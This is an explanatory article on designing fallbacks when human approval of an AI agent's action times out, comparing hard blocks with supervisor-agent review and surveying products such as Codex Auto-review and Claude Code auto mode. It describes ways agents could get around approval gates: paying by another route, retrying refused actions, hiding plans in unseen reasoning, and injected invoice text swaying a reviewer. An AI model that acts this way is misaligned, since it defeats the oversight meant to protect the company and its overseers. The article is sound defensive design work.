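# When human approval of an AI agent's action times out: rejecting the action or sending it to a supervisor agent

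## What can happen when an AI agent asks for approval and nobody answers?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so organisations often make the agent stop and ask a person for permission first. Sometimes the person is asleep or has a long queue of other requests, and doesn't answer. The software's owners have to decide beforehand what it will do in that case. The two main options are to reject the action and tell the agent so, or to send the question to a second AI agent, which approves or refuses in the person's place.

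A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program that sends the model a request, carries out the actions its reply calls for, returns the results to the model and repeats until the work is done. When the model proposes a payment, no money moves until the harness makes the payment, and the harness can instead refuse or stop and ask for approval. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so its reply counts only as a request.

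An approval gate pauses an AI agent's action until someone authorised approves or refuses it. Most actions don't go through one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Web searches and file reads run without interruption. A medium-risk action, such as saving a draft email, triggers a notice and gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk, irreversible or costly actions wait until the user answers. Payments are usually in this last tier. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists them with permanent deletion and outgoing messages as irreversible actions that call for human approval. The sample policy in a Microsoft tutorial lets an agent search documents, forbids it to delete a database, and refers fund transfers to a human for approval.

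### A transfer at 02:00

Suppose that at 02:00 a company's finance agent asks to transfer $5,000 to a vendor. The harness holds the payment and sends out an approval request, a record of the exact action, its target and the reason for it. This request lists the amount, the vendor's account and an unpaid invoice. The system allows five minutes for an answer, but everyone who may approve payments is asleep. At 02:05 the request reaches its timeout, the end of the period set for an answer. The system then applies its fallback policy, the rule for handling a request after a timeout.

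The most obvious reason nobody answers is that the reviewer is asleep, but a notification can also fail to reach anyone or never be sent. On the industrial agent platform described in HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a request appears as a banner on the agent's own page, and sending a message to a person is optional. A reviewer who isn't looking at that page and has no alerts set up won't know that a request is waiting and will time out.

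Requests may also go unanswered because employees have more agent output than they can keep up with. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI developer by its own employees, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their agents wrote. A news report on the study, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), says that waiting on human input accounted for 80% of delays in sessions with Claude, the company's model. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most employers, so these figures may not describe other offices well. The 80% figure also measures waiting, not requests that were never answered, but if a request times out after five minutes, a reply that takes twenty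 has the same effect as no reply.

People are also more likely to be away when an agent runs for longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data on Claude Code, a programming agent. The typical stretch of work between human inputs stayed near 45 seconds, while the longest, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a program for 45 minutes in case it needs their input. Absence is even more likely with scheduled jobs, which can start with nobody present.

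Asking for approval less often helps reduce the overload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and proposes that they decide at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. But the finance agent's request could still go unanswered, because a $5,000 transfer is the kind of action that would still need approval.

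### Seven things the system could do at 02:05

| Outcome | What happens to the transfer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | It stays pending until somebody answers | The task can stall for hours or days |
| Wait and remind | It stays pending, and the approver gets another message | The reminder can go unread like the first message |
| Run the action | The money leaves | Nobody approved it |
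| Skip it | The agent moves on without paying in this round of work | The question stays open |
| Reject it | The request ends in a refusal | A legitimate payment may be late |
| Ask another person | A second approver gets the request | That person may be asleep as well |
| Ask a supervisor agent | A second AI agent approves or refuses | A model's judgment replaces a person's |

HiveMQ offers three of these as settings. "Continue" runs the action as if a person had approved it, "Skip" moves on without running it in the current cycle, and "Reject" cancels it. An operator can choose a setting for a single action, a class of actions or the entire agent, and the most specific one applies. If the operator chooses nothing, the built-in default is Continue after 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes). If a finance agent's payments fell under that default, the $5,000 would go out at 02:05.

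HiveMQ's advice for high-impact actions is much stricter than its default. Actions in its "Controlled" class, such as deleting records or halting a production line, run only after explicit approval, and HiveMQ tells operators to set their timeout behavior to Reject. For overnight work, it suggests paging someone on call or running the agent only during staffed hours. It also offers a third option, a short timeout followed by Continue, but only for actions where running without approval is acceptable. This advice is sensible, but it depends on operators having read it and put each action in the right class.

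Joshi's paper consists largely of "cards", each describing one decision that a harness builder has to make. Card P7 covers approval requests and gives three options. A harness can deny the request after a timeout, which prevents a stall but, in Joshi's phrase, "answers for the person". It can wait with no timeout, which leaves the decision to the person but may stall the work. Or it can wait with no timeout and send one reminder after a delay, which may still stall the work but gives the person a second notice.

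Joshi could observe how five harnesses handle an unanswered approval request, and four of them wait indefinitely. This count is weak evidence because it comes from Joshi's notes on hand-testing ten harnesses, without recorded versions or dates, and Joshi calls the comparison recollection. It is still enough to show that indefinite waiting is a normal design. The products included command-line agents and desktop applications, where the person who typed the task is often still at the keyboard, which may be why their makers saw no need for a limit.

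Waiting for approval also doesn't have to stop the agent's other work. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes, the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can continue with other tasks. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, nonetheless lists approval without a timeout or an escalation path as a bad pattern, because the agent's work can stall indefinitely. Even if the agent can continue with other tasks, the vendor still doesn't get paid while the request is pending.

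Joshi's position depends on whether anyone is present. While a harness is running, it should never answer an approval request automatically. But a separate card, P5, covers work that starts with nobody watching, such as a scheduled job. There the harness should immediately refuse anything that would need a person and tell the agent that nobody is present. If a schedule started the finance agent, this rule would reject the transfer at 02:00. The five-minute wait would serve no purpose, since the job was known to be unattended from the start.

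### Why silence should not count as a yes

Security engineers have long had an answer to a related question, whether a system should allow or deny access by default. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling access to stored data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless its conditions for granting it are met, rather than allow everything that no rule forbids. They credit this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

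Their argument rests on what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and their complaints soon expose the fault, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong ones in, which nobody may notice in normal use. The modern terms are fail closed, for stopping the action when a safeguard does not work, and fail open, for letting it run.

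The same reasoning applies well to an absent approver, which is a safeguard that isn't working. If the finance agent's payment is wrongly blocked, the vendor will ask about the money. If a wrong payment goes out at 02:05, the company may not learn of it until someone reconciles the accounts, and the money may be gone by then. Letting actions run when nobody answers also creates a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder did not have to consider. The approval step would protect the company only while people were watching, so a mistaken or manipulated agent would get its worst actions through by proposing them at night.

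Most current guidance is against letting the action go ahead when nobody answers. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed rule system for company agents, a timeout can lead to termination or a hold, but never to execution. Temporal, which makes workflow software, has a worked example called *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* that cancels a risky action when the time runs out. The developer who writes as El Bruno (2026) argues in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* that "Silence is not consent", and built a demonstration in which an agent tries to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. The program asks up to five times, allows five seconds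 for each answer, and then denies the purchase.

Rejecting an action when nobody answers can also cause harm. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent finds that a product has failed its quality checks and asks to stop the production line. The timeout is set to Reject, so if nobody answers within ten minutes, the line keeps running. Failing closed can therefore be dangerous when the blocked action is itself a safety measure. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised denial of use as a security violation in its own right, and they offered their principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

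For the $5,000 transfer the narrowing is easier. Running it on silence is out. Waiting postpones the decision, which is fine if the invoice can wait and no use if it can't. A second approver is well worth trying, but that person's five minutes can run out too, and then the same question comes back. Skipping resembles rejection with less said about it. Two policies settle the matter without a person. A hard block rejects the action and notifies the agent. Supervisor review sends the request to a supervisor agent, a separate AI model instance whose task is to approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions, and attaches a flag, a mark showing that no person answered and that a supervisor agent handled the request. (IMDA uses "supervisor" for an agent that hands out work to other agents, which is a different job.)

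### What the fallback can damage

A fallback policy affects both the payment awaiting approval and how people and agents treat the approval gate afterward. The comparison therefore also needs to consider the integrity of the approval process, meaning the degree to which those entitled to approve actions do so after real review, the action that runs is the one they approved, and the record is truthful. The five conditions below are a working list for this comparison, drawn from several sources rather than a published standard.

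1. Only an authorised party approves.
2. The action that runs is the one that party approved.
3. The record shows truthfully who decided.
4. Reviewers still read the requests, and can refuse them.
5. Asking stays easier than going around the gate.

An organisation has to give an approver authority before a request arrives. In the design of *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the policy names the role that an approver must hold, and the system links each decision to a chain of authority. Being available at 02:00 doesn't by itself give an employee or a supervisor agent the right to approve a payment.

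The second condition guards against the agent changing an action after it has been approved. If the reviewer approves a payment of $5,000 to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the new payment is unauthorised. *Agent-First Tool API* deals with this by saving the complete call, including the tool's name and all its parameters, before anyone reviews it. After approval, the system runs the saved copy, so the agent can't alter it in between.

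An unanswered request can also be recorded as if a person had refused it. HiveMQ notes that some regulated actions require a recorded human decision, and recommends Reject on timeout for them because the log will then contain a refusal even if nobody answers. But no human made that decision. Joshi describes a similar fault, in which a program that is shutting down answers an open request with "cancel" and the harness later treats this as a person's refusal. An auditor needs to be able to tell "the finance director said no" from "the time ran out". Logging the items AWS lists would make that possible: the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the decision and any escalation.

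Careful review is harder to verify, because careless and careful approvals leave the same log entry. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts click approve by reflex. IMDA suggests checking for this indirectly, by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. Very low figures on either measure may mean that people have stopped reading. Low figures don't prove neglect, but they are a reason to look closer, since a reviewer might also reject little because few of the agent's proposals are wrong.

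The last condition concerns the people who configure agents as much as the agents themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder called for protection that is easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly. When it is a nuisance, it can be very easy to bypass. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that Claude Code has a mode with no gates, and Joshi reports one occasion when a run of harmless approval requests pushed people toward a harness's permissive mode. A finance team that finds a list of stalled payments every morning may start looking for a similar setting.

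## How does a hard block work, and what should the agent be told?

For the 02:00 transfer, a hard block works like this:

| Time | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Saves the request, holds the payment and alerts the approvers |
| 02:00 to 02:05 | Accepts one answer from anyone entitled to give it |
| 02:05 | Closes the request as expired, for good |
| Just after 02:05 | Tells the agent that the payment did not go through, and why |
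| Just after 02:05 | Logs the expiry |

### Closing the request once and for all

The harness has to save the request first. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, uses the example of a finance agent's $5,000 transfer and gives each request a unique ID and a "pending" status. The tutorial keeps its requests in memory, but Microsoft notes that a real system would use more durable storage, such as a database. If a system that kept requests only in memory crashed before anyone responded, the request would be lost. Nobody could approve the transfer, and the agent might never be told what had happened to its request.

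The ID matters most when several requests are open. Joshi warns that if a harness has only one slot for "the current request", an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw. A director who taps Approve for a $40 subscription could then release the $5,000. Joshi's preferred design matches each answer to an ID and rejects the answer if the ID is unknown or already has one.

The hardest case is an approval that arrives right at the deadline. Suppose the director wakes up and taps Approve just as the clock reaches 02:05. One part of the program tries to close the request as approved while another tries to close it as expired. If each part first checks that the request is pending and then writes its own result, both checks can succeed, and the payment goes out while the log shows an expiry. The usual remedy is an atomic update, a single indivisible operation that changes the status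 only if it is still "pending". The first update then decides the outcome, and the second changes nothing.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer for agent actions that works this way. On one workstation, Fatmi sent a million duplicates of the same action through 64 parallel workers, and none ran twice. In another test, 500 processes waiting on one approval all received the same decision. Neither test covered an approval that arrives at about the same time as the deadline, so a builder still needs to test that case repeatedly. Joshi recommends thirty repetitions for a similar race, in which someone stops the agent while a request is open.

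The log should record an expiry under its own status. *Require human approval for agent tool calls*, a guide from Permit, describes a gateway between agents and the tools they use. The gateway's history page lists each request as approved, rejected, timed out or cancelled. Microsoft's toolkit also has a separate timeout state, but the tutorial's sample run prints "DENY" as the final decision. A developer who logs only that final decision won't be able to tell an expiry from a refusal.

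### Which systems deny by default

A hard block is now a common default, but its trigger and strictness vary.

| System | What triggers the fallback | Default | Can the operator let the action run instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | No answer within 300 seconds | Deny | Yes |
| Permit's gateway | No answer within five minutes | Reject | No |
| OpenClaw | No approval screen within reach | Deny | Yes |
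| Faramesh | A timeout or a failure of the control layer | Deny | No |
| AARM, waiting for a person | A timeout the operator sets | Deny (recommended) | Not ruled out |
| AARM, waiting for information | A timeout the operator sets | Deny (required) | No |

The product rows describe Permit's gateway as of December 2026, and Microsoft's toolkit and OpenClaw 2026.6.9 as of June.

Microsoft lets a builder choose "allow" on timeout but calls this rare, since an unimportant action would not have needed a person's approval. A second tutorial, Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, extends the denial to cases where the approval program crashes or nobody has set one up.

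Permit lets reviewers extend the deadline but doesn't change what happens when it passes. In the last minute before the deadline, a reviewer can add five minutes, up to an hour in total. This helps a reviewer who has opened the request and wants to check the invoice, but not one who is asleep. As on HiveMQ's platform, alerts outside the admin dashboard are optional.

OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer, has a setting called "askFallback". According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the setting applies when the agent needs approval and no approval screen is reachable. This differs slightly from a timeout, which can also happen when a screen is reachable but nobody is looking at it. The default is to deny the command. An operator can instead allow commands on a pre-approved list, or allow everything. A user can undo the safe default with a single command, a preset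 named "yolo", which turns off the approval prompts and sets askFallback to allow everything.

The last two rows come from Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. Errico (2026) published it in February in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. Vanta, a compliance software company, has since donated it to an industry body, where a working group is still developing it (Cloud Security Alliance, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*).

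Errico separates two reasons for pausing an action. Under "step-up", the action waits for a person's approval. Under "defer", it waits because the system lacks the information to decide, for example when an agent changes a password outside the usual maintenance hours. When a deferred action times out, the system must deny it, and no setting may override this. When a step-up action times out, Errico only recommends denial. The 02:00 transfer is waiting for a person, so it comes under the weaker rule. It is odd that the rule is weaker here, because actions usually go to a person when they are too risky to run automatically.

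Some designs keep the request open after the deadline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its own version of "defer", in which the system waits for a condition, such as a security check finishing. If the deadline passes first, the system evaluates the action again, and often pauses it or escalates it to someone else. This suits a check that is merely slow, but for the transfer it would delay the decision that a hard block makes at 02:05.

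### What to do with a late answer

At 07:30 the director finds the alert from 02:00 and taps Approve. This is a late answer, a person's decision that arrives after the timeout, and it should not trigger the payment. Joshi describes a closely related bug, in which someone stops the agent but the old request stays on the screen, and a late "Allow" still runs the action. Under Joshi's rule, stopping the agent withdraws every open request, and the harness refuses any later answer. The harness should also withdraw a request when it expires and refuse any later answer to it.

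The director's approval is based on the facts as of 02:00. Since then, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the vendor may have sent a corrected one. The agent learned at 02:05 that the payment had not gone through, and it may have scheduled a new one for the morning. If the old payment now runs as well, the vendor is paid twice, for a total of $10,000.

An approval can go out of date without anyone making a mistake. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change, including a sensor network and a program that assigns computing jobs. They took actions that were acceptable when first checked and rechecked them against conditions eight simulation steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system.

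Age alone didn't predict which verdicts would change. In a simulated online marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts had changed in either direction after one step, and 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, almost half had changed after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. A step can be a fraction of a second, and invoices change far more slowly than radio interference, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often a five-hour-old payment approval would be wrong. But because verdicts can change after a single step, a harness should check the facts again, however recent the approval.

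The harness should therefore reject the director's late answer and explain that the request expired at 02:05 and no money moved. It can then offer to open a new request with the current invoice, balance and account number. It should also log the late answer with its actual time, so nobody later mistakes it for approval of the next action that ran.

The new request should also go through all the automatic checks again. Two designs do this even when the person answers in time. In Fatmi's, a person's approval is one more fact the system considers when it applies its rules again, and doesn't start the action by itself. The resulting permit can expire, after which the system must evaluate the action again. The system proposed in *Right to History* (2026), which keeps verifiable records of what agents do, sends an approved action back through every check because the agent's permissions may have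 changed during the wait.

Asking the director to approve the new payment request, rather than counting the late "yes" toward it, takes a few seconds and could prevent a double payment. Automatic checks of permissions and spending limits won't reveal that a colleague has already paid the invoice, unless someone has built a check for that. For a minor action that is easy to undo, such as creating a draft report, carrying the late approval over would be reasonable.

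OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable procedure for denied actions in Codex, the company's programming agent. A user can choose a recent denial from a list and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

If the director refuses the payment after the timeout, the harness should still record the refusal and pass it on to the agent, even though the payment is already blocked. Otherwise, the agent may submit the same payment again at 08:00, perhaps to a different approver.

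Fatmi's system recognises repeated actions by a hash, a short code computed from the action's content, so two requests for the same transfer may have the same hash. If the system stored the 02:05 denial under that hash, the director's new request in the morning could match it and fail immediately. Closing the individual request under its own ID avoids this.

### "Nobody answered" and "a person refused"

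When the director refuses a transfer, the agent learns something about the payment, but when the request times out because the director is asleep, it learns only that nobody was available. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a refusal might drop a valid invoice and tell a colleague that the director rejected the vendor. If it keeps notes between sessions, it might also hold back next month's payment. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may keep submitting a payment the director has already refused until somebody approves it.

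The agent often can't tell what happened from a bare result. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of commands that don't return as agents expect, points out that a slow software build and an unanswered question can both end in a timeout. A skipped action can return the same success code as a completed one. The harness can distinguish these cases, so it should include what happened in its message to the agent.

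Joshi's rule is that every refusal message names the source of the refusal and states that the action was not performed. The source might be a person, a rule, a safety check or the absence of anyone to ask. In Joshi's example of breaking this rule, someone stops the agent while a request is open, and the harness sends the model "denied, do not retry" even though nobody denied the request.

Codex is a partial precedent for treating timeouts and denials differently. Its timeouts happen when an automatic reviewer, itself an AI agent, takes too long. OpenAI reports them separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. That is also true when the reviewer is a person. But an automatic reviewer may be working again within seconds, while a sleeping director may be unavailable for six hours, so the advice on when to retry has to be different.

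Permit also sends the agent different messages for a rejection and a timeout. After a rejection, the agent receives the administrator's reason. After a timeout, it receives a notice that the request "timed out after 5m without a response" and an instruction to contact the administrator or retry later. "Later" is too vague for an agent working at night. If it asked again as soon as each request expired, it would send about 70 more alerts by 08:00.

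A poor message for the finance agent would be:

> Error: transfer denied. Try again.

It wrongly suggests that somebody refused, and it invites an immediate retry. A better one would be:

> The $5,000 transfer to Hallam Supplies did not go through. Nobody answered request 4127 before it expired at 02:05, so nobody has approved or refused the payment. Do not attempt it by another route or in smaller amounts. You can continue with work that does not depend on it. Approvers are available from 08:00. Check then that the invoice is still unpaid, and submit a new request.

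The message needs the instruction about other routes even though nobody refused, because an agent that reads "this is not a refusal" could conclude that it is free to find another way to pay. OpenAI gives a similar instruction after denials, telling Codex not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The rest of the message gives the agent something useful to do. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) likewise recommends that tools respond to errors in general with the cause and a suggested next step, where a conventional program might return only an error code.

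Even a good message won't guarantee good behaviour. Joshi leaves open whether models will retry a refused action in a different form, but one of Joshi's small experiments gives reason for caution. A model kept writing its closing message twice. Telling it not to made no difference over ten runs, but changing how the harness displayed the messages solved the problem. Repeating a closing message is much less serious than repeating a payment, but the lesson probably carries over, so the harness should enforce "not before 08:00" itself by refusing new requests for the same payment until then. Codex also limits denials, interrupting the agent after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

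The message also has to reach the right agent. OpenClaw reports a denial to the main agent so that it stops waiting for the command to finish. It doesn't report denials to subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts. If a subagent proposed the transfer, the main agent or the person running it would have to handle the denial.

### What the agent can do while it waits

Permit's gateway holds the agent's call open until someone decides or the time runs out. This is simple to set up, since the agent's software waits for a response as it would for any other call. But if the connection drops during the wait, the gateway cancels the request. Where a company requires agents to register their identity, the registration will usually expire before a person answers, because it lasts 60 seconds by default. An approved call still runs, but the agent has to register again before its next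 one.

Other designs, including Pan and Hou's, let the agent do other work in the meantime. OpenClaw can also handle approvals in the background and report the result to the agent's session.

Errico's rules for deferred actions also suit a payment awaiting approval, where the system has to determine which other work is safe to do. The system must pause any action that needs the paused action's output, and unrelated actions should continue. The finance agent would have to wait to email the vendor a payment confirmation, but it could sort the day's receipts.

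Some dependencies are harder to spot. Suppose the agent also wants to pay another supplier $8,000 from the same account. Errico's rule would let that payment continue because it doesn't need any output from the first, but the account may not hold enough for both. A builder would need to count shared balances and similar limits as dependencies too. Sato's draft internet standard for referring agents' decisions to people treats read-only operations separately from the changes it prohibits during a wait. A builder who isn't sure which actions depend on each other can reasonably allow reads and block changes.

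Paused actions can also pile up. An agent that works all night might leave dozens of requests, each with other actions waiting behind it. Errico requires a limit on the number of deferred actions in a session, after which the system denies new ones. Permit similarly caps pending requests, at 50 by default. These limits can block an urgent request when less important ones have already filled the queue.

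When the deadline passes, the harness has to handle the actions waiting on the payment as well as the payment itself. The confirmation email should not go out just because the request it was waiting for has closed. The simplest approach is to cancel every action that depended on the payment and list those actions in the agent's notification.

### What a hard block guarantees

If the harness works correctly, a hard block guarantees that this payment will not run through this approval gate, but the agent may have other ways to pay. Errico notes that a gateway covers only the tools connected through it, not direct web requests or commands typed into the operating system. If the finance agent has the bank's access key and can run its own programs, it could send the payment by bypassing the gate.

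Fatmi closes this gap by having the payment tool itself reject any request without a valid permit. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But on Fatmi's broader measure, which covers all attempts, 99.93% complied with the permit rule in normal operation, which implies that about seven in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these failures to faults and malformed requests introduced on purpose during testing, but real systems have both too.

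A hard block can also leave the rest of the work half done, which may be unsafe. Before asking for approval, the finance agent might have moved $5,000 out of savings, marked the invoice as paid and told the vendor to expect the money. Blocking the transfer doesn't undo any of these steps. Errico's rule that a denied action must have no effect on the systems it targets doesn't cover the steps that led up to it.

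After the timeout, the agent can undo some of this by moving the money back and marking the invoice as unpaid. It can't unsend the email, and some tasks are much harder to reverse. If an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and the approval request for the last step times out, customers' changes may be split between two copies. For work like that, the agent should request approval for the whole change before starting.

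## How does supervisor review work, and what is the flag for?

Under supervisor review, when the time for human approval runs out, a second AI agent examines the request and decides what happens to it. A hard block stops every such request without examining it, whether it is a routine payment to a long-standing vendor or a payment to an account that first appeared in an email an hour ago.

### The transfer at 02:05

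The first five minutes are the same as under a hard block, and no human answers. At 02:05 the harness keeps the request open, attaches the flag and sends evidence to the supervisor agent.

| Item | For the $5,000 transfer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Pay $5,000 to Hallam Supplies, with the full account number | The saved request |
| Reason | The invoice is unpaid and due today | The finance agent |
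| Current facts | The account matches the vendor register, and the invoice is still unpaid | The company's records at 02:05 |
| Instructions | What the director has told the finance agent to do | The conversation log |
| Recent activity | The agent's other payments that night | The harness's log |
| Gate rule | Payments over $1,000 need a person's approval | The company's policy |
| Flag | Two approvers alerted at 02:00, no answer by 02:05 | The harness |

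If the finance agent has misread the invoice or accepted a forged one, its stated reason will contain the same error, so the harness should itself look up the account and the invoice.

The supervisor agent returns a decision with reasons, such as "approve: known account, invoice unpaid, amount within the night limit". Ordinary software then checks that the company allows the supervisor agent to make that decision. If the decision is an approval and passes this check, the harness runs the saved payment. If the supervisor agent refuses, the harness passes the refusal and the reason to the finance agent. Either way, the harness adds the supervisor agent's identity and the time to the flag, and lists the request for the director to check in the morning.

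The director might answer at 02:05:20, while the supervisor agent is still working. The request is still open and the director has more authority, so the harness should take the director's answer and discard the review. A refusal at 07:30 is harder to handle, because the supervisor agent may have approved the payment five hours earlier, and then the company can only try to get the money back. Under a hard block, a late refusal does no harm because the payment was never made.

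This sequence is a composite. Several products contain parts of it, and the best documented part is the AI reviewer.

### An AI reviewer in a person's place

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in the project's folder and run commands, usually without network access. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Requests normally go to the user, but since April 2026 users can send them to a reviewer agent instead, through Auto-review. OpenAI says this changes the reviewer but grants no new permissions. The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewer agent handles only actions that would have needed approval anyway.

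*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It therefore interrupted users 3 times instead of 720. These figures don't show whether the 713 approvals were right, and the proportions depend on how tightly each user sets the sandbox.

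Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for using a separate reviewer instead of letting the main agent judge its own requests. OpenAI trains the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the approval gate as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Keeping that decision in a separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. But the reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a different job, and two similar models may still make the same mistakes.

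The reviewer looks for four kinds of danger: sending data where it shouldn't go, searching for passwords and keys, lasting damage to security settings, and destruction. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them. For a high-risk action, the user must also have given enough authorisation, and the action must not break any rule. The reviewer must deny a critical-risk action.

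The authorisation test is hard to apply to the 02:00 transfer. In Codex, an action can count as authorised if the user explicitly requested it. The finance director may have told the agent to "pay the vendors when invoices fall due", but the company set up an approval gate because it didn't consider such a general instruction enough to authorise a $5,000 transfer. If the supervisor agent accepts the same instruction as authorisation at 02:05, the gate gives no protection at night. The company has to write down in advance which payments the supervisor agent may approve when nobody answers.

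### What the reviewer sees

Auto-review gives the reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, but OpenAI notes that it rarely does. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers, so it can't catch an agent that plans something harmful there and then writes an innocent-looking request. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend monitoring that reasoning separately.

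Claude Code has a comparable feature called auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups such as file reads. Claude Code removes the tool results, so hostile instructions in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly.

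Leaving out results can leave the classifier without information it needs to judge an action. Suppose Claude proposes to delete a folder and gives its location as a variable whose value came from an earlier command's output. The classifier didn't receive that output, so it can't determine which folder would be deleted. It blocks the deletion until Claude writes out the location or the user names it.

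The same choice arises with a supervisor agent for payments. If it can read the invoice, it can compare the account numbers, but a forged invoice might include a line claiming that the finance department has already approved the payment. Hiding the invoice from the supervisor keeps that line from influencing it but also prevents the comparison.

Agent Mesh, a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, leaves the choice to the operator. Agent Mesh's *Supervisor Protocol* describes a setting that replaces long or text-heavy values with their length, type and hash. It also advises supervisors to judge structural facts, such as whether a file is inside the project's folder, rather than whether its content looks safe. For the transfer, ordinary software could compare the invoice with the vendor register and give the supervisor agent only the result. This would keep most hostile text away from the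 supervisor while still giving it the most important fact, whether the invoice matches the register.

### What happens after a denial

When Auto-review denies an action, Codex gets the reviewer's reasons and may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise it has to stop and ask the user. In most Claude Code sessions since version 2.1.208, the agent gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Reasons help an agent find an acceptable alternative, but they also help an agent that is trying to get around the reviewer. The reason "the account is not in the vendor register" is worth passing on to the finance agent because it lets the agent ask the vendor for correct details.

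Both products also limit how often an agent can be denied and still carry on.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials overall | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | 20 in a session |
| What resets the count in a row | Any result other than a denial | Any allowed action |
| At the limit | Codex ends the turn | The user gets approval prompts again |
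| If nobody can be prompted | Codex ends the turn | The action doesn't run, and the agent keeps working |

A turn is the agent's work in response to one user message. In Claude Code, approving a prompted action switches auto mode back on.

Returning to manual approval makes sense when the user is nearby. At 02:20 it would only start another five-minute wait, and then the request would go back to the supervisor agent that had just refused three payments. An overnight system should instead block the finance agent's payment requests until morning and let the agent do other work.

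A user can also overturn a single denial. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials per conversation and lets the user approve one retry of a denied action. It marks the retry as approved by the user. The reviewer takes the marker into account but can still deny the action if the policy forbids users to override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, the user opens a "Recently denied" list and retries the action with a manual approval.

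A supervisor agent shouldn't be able to overrule the finance director's judgment on company payments, so a new request that the director approves in the morning should go through only the automatic checks.

### Before the person or after the silence

When Auto-review is on in Codex, or auto mode is on in Claude Code, an AI reviewer takes the person's place without waiting for a human answer first. Supervisor review after a timeout uses the AI reviewer only if no person has answered in time.

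Asking a person before the supervisor agent affects which requests the supervisor gets. Trębacz and colleagues describe many of the actions that Codex refers for approval as mundane, such as network calls and simple scripts. If a company sends only its riskiest actions to a person, its supervisor agent will also get only risky actions, because it reviews the requests that the person didn't answer. The order also affects what can happen after the review. Codex can stop and ask the user when it finds no safe alternative, but at 02:05 the system has already asked a person and received no reply.

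Two other systems come closer to supervisor review after a timeout. Agent Mesh is meant partly for overnight runs that stall while people sleep. Its supervisor is a separate program, supplied by the operator, that repeatedly checks the gateway for pending requests. Each request includes the time remaining. The supervisor can approve it, deny it, or leave it pending and notify a person. It therefore acts before the deadline, while a person can still answer, and the gateway rejects a second decision on the same request. To give people the first chance to answer, an operator could write a supervisor that ignores each request until its last minute.

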